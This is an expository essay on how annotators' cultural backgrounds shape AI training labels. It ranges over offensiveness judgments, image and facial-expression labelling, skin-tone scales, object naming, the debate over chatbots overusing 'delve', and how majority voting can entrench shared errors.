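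One standard is what the platform's users find offensive. If most users are North American, D3CODE's figures suggest that the comment is offensive. If the platform gave all eight regions an equal vote, the result would be a four-to-four tie. On a worldwide platform, Indians and Nigerians are also users, so a company that hires them as annotators is sampling its own audience. But under this standard, a majority can outvote a small group every time. In the 2023 preprint of *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani and colleagues warned that defining harm by a culture's values can conflict with fairness to marginalised people within that culture.

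Whether the comment counts as offensive under a written policy depends on the policy's definition. Half of D3CODE's participants received a definition of extremely offensive language as profanity or very rude language that uses "fighting or hurtful words" to insult someone. The comment contains no swearing or direct insult, so it would probably not qualify. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make somebody leave the discussion, and a gay reader might well leave. Lee and colleagues' definition of hate speech covers offensive remarks that target people for their sexual orientation, which arguably includes this comment too.

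Users can read a written moderation policy and appeal against decisions, and a requester can check whether annotators in Manila and Manchester apply it in the same way. But somebody has to choose its values, and if a company consults only its own staff, their cultural bias replaces that of the annotators. If the policy uses a vague term such as "disrespectful", the company has to specify whose reaction counts and consult the people whom the posts target.

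Whether an unusual label is an error also depends on the standard chosen. Suppose a Nigerian annotator marks the comment as inoffensive, as most of D3CODE's participants in Nigeria and Ghana did. If the standard is what most Americans find offensive, the label is wrong. If the standard is the opinion of users worldwide, it is a legitimate vote. Under a written policy, it is wrong only if the annotator misread the comment or misapplied the rule.

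Requesters can also collect more than one kind of judgment. Parrish and colleagues built a test of 6,448 prompts, each combining a short question with a picture, in six Asian countries and territories. Local annotators judged a sample of models' answers for safety and, separately, for cultural appropriateness. One prompt asks about giving a clock as a present. The gift is harmless, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral, so an answer that recommends it is safe but inappropriate. An annotator with only one label would have to choose between those judgments. Recording both requires local annotators for every place the model is used, and the developer must still decide what the model should do when they conflict.

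## Labels for images of people, faces and objects

Annotators often have to interpret images, and some labels take more social judgment than others. Describing a stranger takes a lot, reading a facial expression somewhat less, matching skin to a colour chart less still, and naming a saucepan hardly any. If cultural mismatch arises mainly from social judgment, annotators in different countries should disagree most about people and least about objects. Studies that gave the same pictures to annotators in several countries roughly fit this prediction, but they measured disagreement in such different ways that their results are hard to rank.

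### Describing a stranger

Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, gave the same American portraits to annotators in India and the United States. The 597 portraits came from the Chicago Face Database and showed people aged 17 to 40 with neutral expressions, all in the same grey T-shirt against a white background. On the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight, 107 Indian and 116 American annotators typed ten words or two-word phrases for each portrait they saw. Three people from each country described every portrait. The researchers then sorted the answers by theme:

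| What the description mentioned at least once | Indian annotators | American annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68% | 74% |
| Age | 62% | 63% |
| Race, ethnicity, nationality or religion | 38% | 41% |
| Shape or size of the body or features | 67% | 75% |
| An opinion, such as "beautiful" or "normal" | 26% | 22% |
| Personality | 21% | 18% |
| Emotion or mental state | 26% | 36% |

All the differences except those for age and personality were statistically significant, but none was larger than ten percentage points. Indian annotators gave opinions about the person somewhat more often. Americans more often named an emotion or a state of mind, even though the faces had neutral expressions. The vocabulary differed too. To describe one Latino man, an Indian annotator wrote "wheatish skin", an Indian English term for light brown, and an American wrote "tan".

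None of these answers is a mistake, since a description can leave out a person's age and still be correct. The differences matter because a model trained on descriptions learns what to mention as well as what is in the picture. A model trained on the Indian answers would probably mention people's looks a little more and their mood a little less.

Whether annotators mentioned race or ethnicity depended far more on the race of the person in the portrait than on the annotator's country. Indian and American annotators both mentioned it in 62% of their descriptions of Asian women. For White women, the figures were 30% in India and 28% in the United States. Otterbacher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that annotators treat White people as the default, a habit that a model could learn from either group's descriptions.

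The American labels for emotion may be more troublesome than the Indian ones. Americans mentioned an emotion in 41% of their descriptions of Black men and 30% of those of White men, while the Indian figures were 24% and 29%. A model trained on the American labels might learn to see emotion in Black men's neutral faces more often than in White men's. Otterbacher and colleagues did not test whether the gap between the countries varied with the race of the person photographed, and Black men and White men are the two most contrasting of the eight groups, so the pattern needs confirmation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that annotators from the content's own country give the fairest labels.

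Nationality may not explain all of the differences between the two groups. White women wrote about half of the American descriptions, so some of the contrast could reflect who signed up. The American annotators also earned 30 cents per portrait, while the Indian annotators earned 20.

Annotators in rich countries also speculate about people in images, so an unfounded guess about a stranger is poor evidence that the annotator is from a distant country. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports that Dutch and German annotators often assumed that a woman with an infant was its mother. One German annotator described two flight attendants in trouser suits, from the Dutch airline KLM, as lesbians.

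Culture may also affect which parts of a scene people mention. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) cites an experiment by Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett in which Japanese and American participants described animated underwater scenes. The Japanese participants said more about the surroundings and the relationships between things. This supports the idea that culture matters, but both countries are rich, so the experiment doesn't show what an annotator in Kenya or India would leave out.

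### Reading expressions

Google researchers used Indian annotators for faces as well as for GoEmotions. Cowen and Keltner (2020) worked with them on *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, which studied whether people make the same faces in the same situations around the world. They trained a model to recognise expressions and ran it on six million videos from 144 countries. The training labels came from English speakers in India, who supplied 273,599 ratings of 186,744 YouTube clips, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. That is about 1.5 ratings per clip, so most clips cannot have had the three ratings needed for a meaningful majority vote.

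English-speaking annotators in India watched clips of one to three seconds, each with one face highlighted, and chose from 28 kinds of expression. Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain that the team gave them no examples or definitions because it wanted to capture how an average person would see each face. This left as much room as possible for the annotators' own habits of interpretation.

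Other models identified what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. Expressions labelled "amusement" were more common in videos of practical jokes, "awe" in those of fireworks and "triumph" in those of sport. About 70% of such associations between expressions and situations held across the 12 world regions in the study.

Scientific American reports that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected to the labels because the annotators all came from one culture and region and had to choose emotion words such as "anger" instead of physical descriptions such as "scowl". The labels therefore presented one country's reading of a face as universal.

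How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Suppose Indian annotators label an expression "triumph" that Brazilians would call "anger". The model would find "triumph" at football matches in both countries. It would be right that the same facial movement occurs at matches in both, which is what Cowen and Keltner wanted to know, but wrong about what Brazilians take it to mean. A company that used the model to decide whether Brazilian customers looked angry would get wrong answers.

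Two other weaknesses affect even the finding about situations. First, if annotators do not distinguish between two expressions, a model trained on their labels will probably miss the difference too. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which compared North America, Europe and Japan, acknowledges this limit and suggests that Japanese categories might have revealed further emotional responses. Second, annotators could see the surroundings. If they chose "triumph" because of a stadium in the background, the model would learn to treat faces common in stadiums as triumphant, which could make the regions look more alike than they are.

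Cowen also co-wrote a later study that addresses much of Barrett's objection, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed a selection of 4,659 pictures of faces to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. The participants photographed themselves copying each expression and rated what it conveyed, choosing from 48 emotions and mental states. Other people then rated the copies made in their own country.

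The copying separated the expression from the person and the background. A smile first seen on an elderly woman at a party now appeared on many people sitting at computers. Brooks and colleagues trained a model to predict each country's average ratings from the copies alone. They did not specify which words were translations of one another, so "joy" in one country could have matched "sadness" in another.

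The model identified 28 kinds of expression with a reliable meaning in at least one country, and 21 of them, including anger, fear, joy, pain and boredom, meant much the same in all six. Others varied more. An expression that people in three countries associated with awkwardness suggested determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. A common pattern accounted for 63% of the variation in the meanings. The remaining 37% overstates the cultural differences, because it includes imperfect translation between four languages and sampling error. Only 227 Ethiopians took part, for example, compared with almost 6,000 Americans.

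These results suggest that Indian annotators can label an American face as joyful or angry with little risk of cultural mismatch, while labels such as "awkward" or "determined" carry more risk. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces*, which compares Indian and American judgments, cites earlier research in 27 countries that also found significant agreement on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

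Broad agreement can coexist with a smaller "in-group advantage", meaning that people read emotion somewhat better in faces from a culture they know. Most of the evidence comes from posed expressions. The few studies of spontaneous expressions, which are what annotators see in ordinary videos, have been inconclusive. Researchers also usually can't ask the people in those videos what they felt, the way Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users what they had meant. When Indian and American annotators disagree about a face, there is often no first-party label to show who is right.

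### Matching skin to a colour scale

Developers use skin tone labels to check whether a vision system works as well for people with dark skin as for those with light skin. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues tested whether an annotator's location affects these labels. Their annotators used the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale, which the Harvard scholar Ellis Monk designed to cover the range of skin tones found across the Americas. Monk also approved the reference answers for the test photographs, which showed 19 people in good and bad lighting.

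The team began with five professional photographers in India and five in the United States. The two groups' answers differed significantly on three images. Two of these showed the same person. The Indian photographers tended to place this person's skin between shades 3 and 5, and the Americans between 5 and 7. A developer who divided the scale into lighter and darker halves could therefore put the person in a different group depending on who labelled the images.

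This is weak evidence of a national difference. A programming error removed one person, so the researchers probably compared 18 people in two lighting conditions, or 36 images. With a threshold of p < 0.05, as many as two of 36 comparisons would be significant by chance. The test may also have missed some differences, because with five photographers per country it could detect only large ones. The typical answer was within one shade of Monk's for 89% of the images among photographers in India and 83% among those in the United States, a difference of at most two images.

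Schumann and colleagues then tested ordinary annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. After training on the scale, five people in each country labelled each of 1,515 images. The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly about each picture and close to 0 when their answers are unrelated to it. The correlation for the 19 people in the photographs was between 0.86 and 0.94 in every country, and it never fell below 0.82 even in poor lighting.

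The countries nevertheless showed systematic, statistically significant differences, which high agreement within each country had not revealed. Schumann and colleagues suggest that annotators in each country share a "mental model" of where one shade ends and the next begins. Annotators in Ghana and Hungary may see the same colour but draw the boundary between shades in different places, so the result does not show that skin looks darker to people in one country than in another.

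The differences were also fairly small. In every country, the typical answer was on average less than one shade from Monk's, so any two countries were on average less than two shades apart, and probably much closer. When the team combined all 25 answers, the result was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. The training may have helped by teaching everyone the same standard. That standard was made for the Americas, so closeness to Monk's answers does not show that a label matches how Indians or Ghanaians see skin tone.

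The team repeated the exercise on 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of everyday photographs. Annotators in each country were again consistent, and the countries again differed significantly. With so many faces, though, even a very small difference would be statistically significant.

Four of the five countries are below the World Bank's high-income threshold, so the work resembles ordinary outsourced annotation. The fifth is Hungary, and there is no comparison with other rich countries except through the ten photographers. They allow a direct comparison between India and the United States, but they may not be typical. In a pilot, dermatologists had approached the task differently from photographers, trying to judge the skin under people's clothes. An annotator's profession, as well as their country, can change how they read the question.

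### Naming household objects

The best counter-evidence comes from photographs of objects. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) examines why image recognition models do worse on pictures from poorer homes. It uses Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 54 countries. The labels are first-party, supplied by people in each home, who also took the pictures. Before attributing the gap to the models, the team had to check whether a word such as "sofa" meant different things in different places.

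Gustafson and colleagues began with ten annotators in South East Asia, who disagreed with the household's label on 2,476 images, about 18% of those they checked. The team then asked annotators elsewhere whether they accepted the labels on these disputed images. People from the region where the picture was taken rejected the household's label slightly more often than outsiders did (49.1% versus 46.8%), though they should have accepted it more often if local knowledge were important. The team concluded that regional differences in what the labels mean were not a significant source of variation in the dataset.

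Annotators disagreed most with labels such as "toilet paper", which they rejected 88% of the time, "refrigerators" (84%) and "toothbrushes" (79%). They rejected "medication" only 10% of the time and "books" 15%. Another possible explanation for the rejections is that households named objects by their use, while annotators judged them by their appearance. If a family cleans its teeth with something that doesn't look like a toothbrush, a person in the same region but a different kind of home may be as puzzled as someone on another continent. Household income or way of life would then matter more than geography.

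The result is evidence against the idea that annotators generally need to be local to name everyday objects. It is much weaker evidence about annotators in poorer countries who label pictures from rich ones.

Gustafson and colleagues pooled pictures from rich and poor places when they compared local annotators with outsiders. Their average could therefore miss difficulty that outsiders had with American kitchens, because it also includes homes in Nigeria and India. They also defined "local" by continent, so a Brazilian counts as local to a house in the United States, and an Indian as local to one in Japan.

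A picture entered the comparison only if at least one of the ten annotators in South East Asia had questioned its label. The comparison would therefore have missed any wrong label that all ten accepted because they misunderstood an unfamiliar object. Even if local annotators and outsiders rejected labels at equal rates, they might have done so for different pictures, or proposed different names for the same picture.

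There is also some doubt about who the annotators were. The main text describes 79 people in six countries on five continents, who gave 12,507 answers. According to an appendix, there were only 44 people, in India, Nigeria, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and one annotator from each country judged each image. The answers average 5.05 per image, which fits five countries better than six. If the appendix is right, no European judged any of the images, including the European photographs, about half of which came from high-income homes.

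A direct test would have annotators in India and the United States name the objects in photographs taken only in wealthy countries, then compare their answers with the owners' labels. The two groups would probably do equally well on chairs and cups. Indian annotators might do worse on a waste disposal unit or a Thanksgiving decoration, which an outsider can see clearly without knowing what it is.

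Labelling street scenes for driving systems also takes both visual skill and local knowledge. An annotator in Nairobi can outline a lorry in Ohio as accurately as an American can, without knowing anything about American life. Recognising a yellow bus as a school bus, which other drivers may have to stop for, takes local knowledge, at least the first time. The requester can supply that knowledge with a picture in the instructions, as one requester in Miceli and Posada's study did by illustrating "mail truck" with US Postal Service vehicles. Annotators can then recognise most school buses, but a few sample faces would not settle what counts as looking awkward.

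## Ratings of chatbot answers and the dispute over "delve"

Annotators who compare two chatbot answers judge the wording as well as the content, and a preference for certain wording is harder to call wrong than a misread joke. In 2024 people argued publicly about why ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more often than people did. One explanation was that African annotators had favoured it. If that is right, the overuse of "delve" is an inverse WEIRD effect that millions of readers have seen.

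### How a slight preference can become a habit

A language model first learns to predict the next word by training on a huge body of text. Developers then adjust it with preference ratings, usually in the four steps that Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, annotators rank different answers to the same prompt. Second, if several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. Third, a second model, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to score any answer. Fourth, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the ranked answers.

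Reward models commonly assume that the chance of an annotator choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If two answers have equal scores, annotators should choose each one 50% of the time. If they choose answers containing a certain word 52.4% of the time, all else being equal, the word adds about 0.096 to an answer's score. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. In theory, training then multiplies the odds that an answer contains the word by e^(0.096/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the word appeared in 1% of answers before training, the share would rise to 2.6% with β at 0.1 and to 55% with β at 0.02. Real training does not follow the theory exactly, but the example shows how a preference too small to notice could make a word noticeably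 more common in a chatbot's answers.

Annotators can do little to stop this, because they judge one set of answers at a time and do not see the same word recur in many others. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, suggest that this explains the spread of "rather than". The phrase rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in language technology papers from 2019 to 0.99 in papers from 2026. When they had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol write papers, it used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words. They also found that preference data and open reward models favour it.

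But a preference in the data does not always change how a model writes. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, a small open model, from before and after preference training and found that the phrase had not become more common. Training can even remove a feature of a model's writing. According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4.1 produced 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and Meta's Llama models produced none, although one Llama model had used a few before its final stages of training. The paper attributes the difference to preference training, but developers make other adjustments at the same stage.

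### Hern's explanation and the evidence from corpora

The journalist Alex Hern popularised the African explanation in the *Guardian* in April 2024. Hern wrote that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. Hern argued that the workers who trained chatbots had supplied examples in that kind of English, which produced a system that "writes slightly like an African".

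For this to be true, the word must be more common in the annotators' English, and people who write that English must have done the relevant work. There is little evidence on the second point. Zimbabwean was the only African nationality in OpenAI's small survey of InstructGPT's annotators. Hern's account also seems to concern annotators who wrote example answers, whereas later experiments tested which answers people chose.

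In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) compared biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024 to find words that had become more common. They excluded words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. This left 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing". "Delves" had increased most, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

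They then searched for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples the English of many countries, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against Hern's explanation, because most national samples contain about a million words, and "delve" appeared only about twice per million words in a larger collection of mostly news text. A typical national sample would therefore contain about two uses, too few to show whether Nigerians use the word twice as often as Britons.

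In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026), a linguist at the University of Nigeria, searched a collection of online news for "delve into". The phrase was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and the rates for Nigeria and Ghana were not among the highest. Ugwuanyi reasonably concludes that Hern's claim lacks support, but the paper does not give separate rates for Nigeria, Britain and the United States, so Nigerians could still use the phrase more than Britons or Americans do. Business English may also differ from news. Because the Indian rate is high, the explanation could also hold if the annotators were South Asian.

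Some Nigerians say that such words are ordinary in their formal English. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Ugwuanyi quotes replies collected by the Nigerian news site *TheCable*. One user wrote that Nigerians had used most of these words in formal writing before AI. Another expected professors to accuse foreign students of using ChatGPT if they wrote "delve". The novelist Elnathan John called Graham's post "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that schools had flogged children for speaking local languages.

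These replies are impressions rather than counts, but the harm they describe does not depend on where ChatGPT got the word. Readers who treat "delve" as proof that a machine wrote a text will suspect people who have always used the word. Hern made a similar point, calling it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like AI. Ugwuanyi objects to that phrase because it suggests that sounding African is undesirable in itself.

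### A first test with Indian participants

Juzek and Ward's first study also examined whether the words come from the later stages of training. They compared Llama 2-Base, trained only to predict text, with Llama 2-Chat, which also had fine-tuning and preference training. They measured entropy, which here shows how hard a text was for each model to predict. Entropy was about the same for human and ChatGPT abstracts with the base model (1.616 and 1.633), but clearly lower for ChatGPT abstracts with the chat model (0.886, compared with 1.051 for human ones).

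Later training had therefore moved Llama towards ChatGPT's way of writing. The comparison cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of other fine-tuning, or the effect of the 21 words from that of other features of ChatGPT's prose. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites Juzek and Ward as concluding that preference training is the most likely origin of such words, but in their first study they called their evidence mixed.

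The evidence was mixed because of one experiment. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and showed them pairs of scientific abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had written from the same summary. In 30 of the pairs, one abstract contained at least three of the 21 words and the other contained none. After excluding careless answers, they had 607 ratings of these pairs.

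Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the overused words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). In half of the 30 pairs, one abstract had a form of "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other abstract about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstract with the overused words, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.651).

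"Delve" was already notorious by the time of the test, and Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had become wary of it. Annotators who rated answers before ChatGPT's release had no such reason to avoid the word, so they may still have favoured it, even though participants in a country with many annotators disliked it. Juzek and Ward also think that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made some abstracts worse. "Surpasses", for example, fits naturally only in an abstract that claims one thing surpasses another.

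### The 2025 experiment

In a second study, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, changed both the texts and the participants. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The Base version had no preference training and the Instruct version did. They gave each word a score based on how much more often Instruct used it:

score = (Instruct's rate − Base's rate) / Base's rate × 100 / 1,000

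A word's score is the percentage increase in its frequency divided by 1,000. "Secondly" rose from 6.1 to 103.4 uses per million words, an increase of about 1,600%, so it scores 1.6. "Of" rose by 2% and scores 0.002. A text's score is the sum of the scores of all its words.

Juzek and Ward next had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts from each of 50 lists of keywords. For each list, they paired abstracts of similar length with the highest and lowest scores for overused words, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. Choosing from generated abstracts avoided forcing words into a text. They also discarded every abstract containing any of the 21 words from the first study, because of the backlash against "delve". The experiment therefore tested preferences for words such as "secondly" and "reliance", but did not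 directly test "delve".

To imitate the people who train chatbots, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Each saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, most of them for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings from the other 213. Participants chose the abstract rich in overused words 52.4% of the time.

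### How strong the 52.4% result is

Juzek and Ward describe this preference as highly significant, mainly because of a chi-square test (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01). The test compares the ratings with an even split and assumes that all 4,039 are independent. But each participant gave about 19 ratings, and somebody who likes formal connecting words in one abstract will probably like them in the next. Nineteen ratings from one person provide less information than single ratings from 19 people, so the test overstates the certainty of the result.

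They also ran a regression that was meant to allow for differences between participants and between pairs. It put the share of choices for the word-rich abstract at 0.524, with a z of 33.20. A z value is the distance between an estimate and some reference value, measured in standard errors. The reference value here was 0, so the large z only rules out the possibility that participants never chose the word-rich abstract. Someone with no preference would choose it half the time, which makes 0.5 the right reference value. The published figures are enough to redo the test:

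standard error = 0.524 / 33.20 ≈ 0.0158

z = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5

This recalculation, which Juzek and Ward do not report, gives a p-value of about 0.13 and a 95% confidence interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%. The uncertainty may be greater still, because the regression estimates the variance between participants at 0.104, and with 213 participants that alone would imply a standard error of about 0.022.

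The experiment does not establish a preference, but one of two or three percentage points is still plausible, and training could amplify it. Participants chose the word-rich abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after collecting the data and suggest that "nuanced" may have put people off, as "delve" had in India.

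The experiment had no participants from rich countries, so even a well-established preference would not show that African or Asian annotators differ from American ones. Americans might have chosen the word-rich abstracts just as often, or more. Researchers would need roughly 6,800 independent ratings from each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 points between them, well above the total Juzek and Ward collected.

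### Explanations that do not depend on dialect

Juzek and Ward leave open why annotators might favour such words. One possibility is that the models sped up a change that younger writers had begun, since annotators tend to be young and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Another is that annotators who skim an unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, moving the work to Ohio would not change which words are rewarded, as long as annotators there worked at the same speed.

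The instructions given to models may also affect their word choice. UltraFeedback, the collection of preference ratings made by GPT-4, includes answers that models wrote under randomly assigned instructions, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the instruction to be honest made models use "rather than" more. Because the instructions were assigned randomly, this is good evidence that a developer's wording can create a verbal habit. Annotators in lower-income countries are an unlikely source of this phrase. Two of the four preference collections the researchers studied had no human annotators, and a third, NVIDIA's, used annotators mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada for general English prompts.

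The words chatbots overuse also change faster than dialects do. In Juzek and Ward's first study, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in GPT-4o mini's, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. They suggest OpenAI may have intervened or annotators may have reacted to the overuse, though their method could also have affected the comparison.

Similar habits appear in other languages. According to the study of Korean abstracts, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's continuations of news articles with human text. GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" in 24 of the 34 languages. A peculiarity of Nigerian English would not obviously cause this, although a model could carry a preference learned from English ratings into other languages.

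### Chatbots' values remain close to WEIRD ones

If ratings carried much of the annotators' culture into chatbots, it should show in chatbots' values as well as their vocabulary. Most studies have found that chatbots express values close to those of WEIRD societies. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey 1,000 times each and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis that reviews this research, identifies the model as GPT-3.5. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, GPT's answers resembled people's less the further their culture was from that of the United States (correlation −0.70).

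Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a test of thinking style that involves picking the two most closely related items out of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies more often pair things of the same kind (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that go together in use (hair and shampoo). GPT's results were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

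Atari and colleagues think the likely cause is that people in WEIRD societies wrote most of the training text. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) offers some support. Of the five older models it tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to WEIRD values, while BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, was further away. But Atari and colleagues did not compare GPT before and after preference training. Annotators in the Philippines and Bangladesh could have moved its values away from American ones and still left it closer to Americans than to anyone else.

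More recent models show a similar leaning. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a career the user's parents opposed. Most prompts indicated the user's country, through either the user's language or a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with World Values Survey results from ten countries.

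On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was 0.82 points for India and largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. That would be surprising if Nigerian annotators had passed on their outlook along with their vocabulary. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey results, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training text.

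A gap of one point has no clear meaning, because the survey measured attitudes to matters such as divorce and obedience, while the AI judges scored advice. The two judges' scores were also only moderately correlated (0.575). And a chatbot that gave everyone the same fairly individualist advice would produce a large gap for Nigeria, which has the lowest survey score of the ten countries, and a negative one for Japan, which has the highest. The Japanese result can therefore be explained without stereotypes.

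Users can shift a chatbot's answers to some extent by asking it to answer from the perspective of a particular culture. *Measuring the Machine* describes a 2024 study in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave Western European answers by default. Prompting them this way brought their answers closer to local values in over 70% of countries.

None of this disproves Hern's explanation, because a chatbot's vocabulary could come from one group of people and its values from another. Annotators' instructions are also more likely to cover hateful content than a word like "delve", so their own habits have more room to influence vocabulary.

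### When an annotator's taste is a mistake

Suppose an annotator in Lagos prefers the answer that contains "delve" because it sounds educated. As with offensive posts, whether that rating is an error depends on the standard. Coyne derives the standard from the annotator's role and distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", annotators apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under "evidence", they help the developer find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under "authority", they decide how the chatbot should behave because they represent the public. Applied to "delve", the roles give different verdicts:

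| Role of the annotator | Standard for the rating | Verdict on a rating based on liking "delve" |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would choose | An error if the developer dislikes the word |
| Evidence about a fact | Whether the answer is true | An error, because style has no bearing on truth |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | What that community likes | Useful if the annotator shares or knows its taste, otherwise misleading |
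| Authority | What a representative group decides | A legitimate vote if the group is representative |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. By that standard, an annotator's liking for "delve" is noise unless OpenAI's researchers share it. Anthropic's 2022 project is closer to evidence, since it mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. In that project, a liking for "delve" was part of what the company had asked for, though the annotators were all American and could say little about what Nigerians find helpful.

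For matters of style, Coyne recommends extension, possibly combined with evidence about what customers like, because no tone is objectively correct and companies have a right to decide how their products sound. On this view, OpenAI may remove "delve" without consulting anyone in Nigeria. The argument gives little weight to people outside the company who are affected, such as Nigerians whose writing now attracts suspicion. Coyne argues that offensiveness is different because community standards define it.

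Developers often fail to tell annotators which role they have. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an annotator could take this as a request to apply company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. If OpenAI wanted plainer English, its instructions were at fault, because an annotator in Lagos who finds the more formal answer more helpful has followed them.

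Coyne proposes collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, with annotators and instructions suited to each. A doctor could judge whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, and the company could use its own style guide to decide whether the answer should say "delve". If annotators give only a single overall rating, one who likes the word may choose the answer with the wrong dose, and the reward model's training data doesn't show whether the annotator chose it for the wording or the dose.

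## How shared errors survive majority voting and reach the model

Majority voting corrects slips such as a wrong click because they rarely happen to several people on the same post. It fails when most of a post's annotators misread it in the same way, as people from one country may do with a foreign joke.

### Three votes on ordinary and difficult posts

Suppose three annotators each label a post as offensive or harmless, and each has a probability p of choosing the wrong label, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do. The chance that two particular annotators err while the third is right is p × p × (1 − p), and any of the three could be the one who is right, so exactly two err with probability 3p²(1 − p). All three err with probability p³. Together:

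majority error = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

Suppose a pool of annotators all come from one country. On 90% of posts, each annotator errs 10% of the time. The other 10% of posts require local knowledge that most of the pool lacks, and each annotator errs on those 70% of the time. These rates are illustrative.

- Ordinary posts: 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.028, so voting cuts the error from 10% to 2.8%.
- Posts that need local knowledge: 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 + 0.343 = 0.784, so voting raises the error from 70% to 78.4%.
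- All posts: 0.9 × 2.8% + 0.1 × 78.4% = 10.4%.

A single annotator from this pool errs on 16% of posts. A merely careless pool could have the same average, with everyone erring 16% of the time on posts of every kind. The two pools respond very differently to extra votes:

| Annotators per post | Error of the careless pool | Error of the pool without local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
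| 3 | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 11 | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| Very many | 0% | 10.0% |

A requester can fix careless errors by paying for more labels, but in the second pool, eleven labels per post give slightly worse results than five. Five votes already remove nearly all the errors on ordinary posts, and on the difficult posts that most annotators misread, adding votes makes the wrong label more likely to win.

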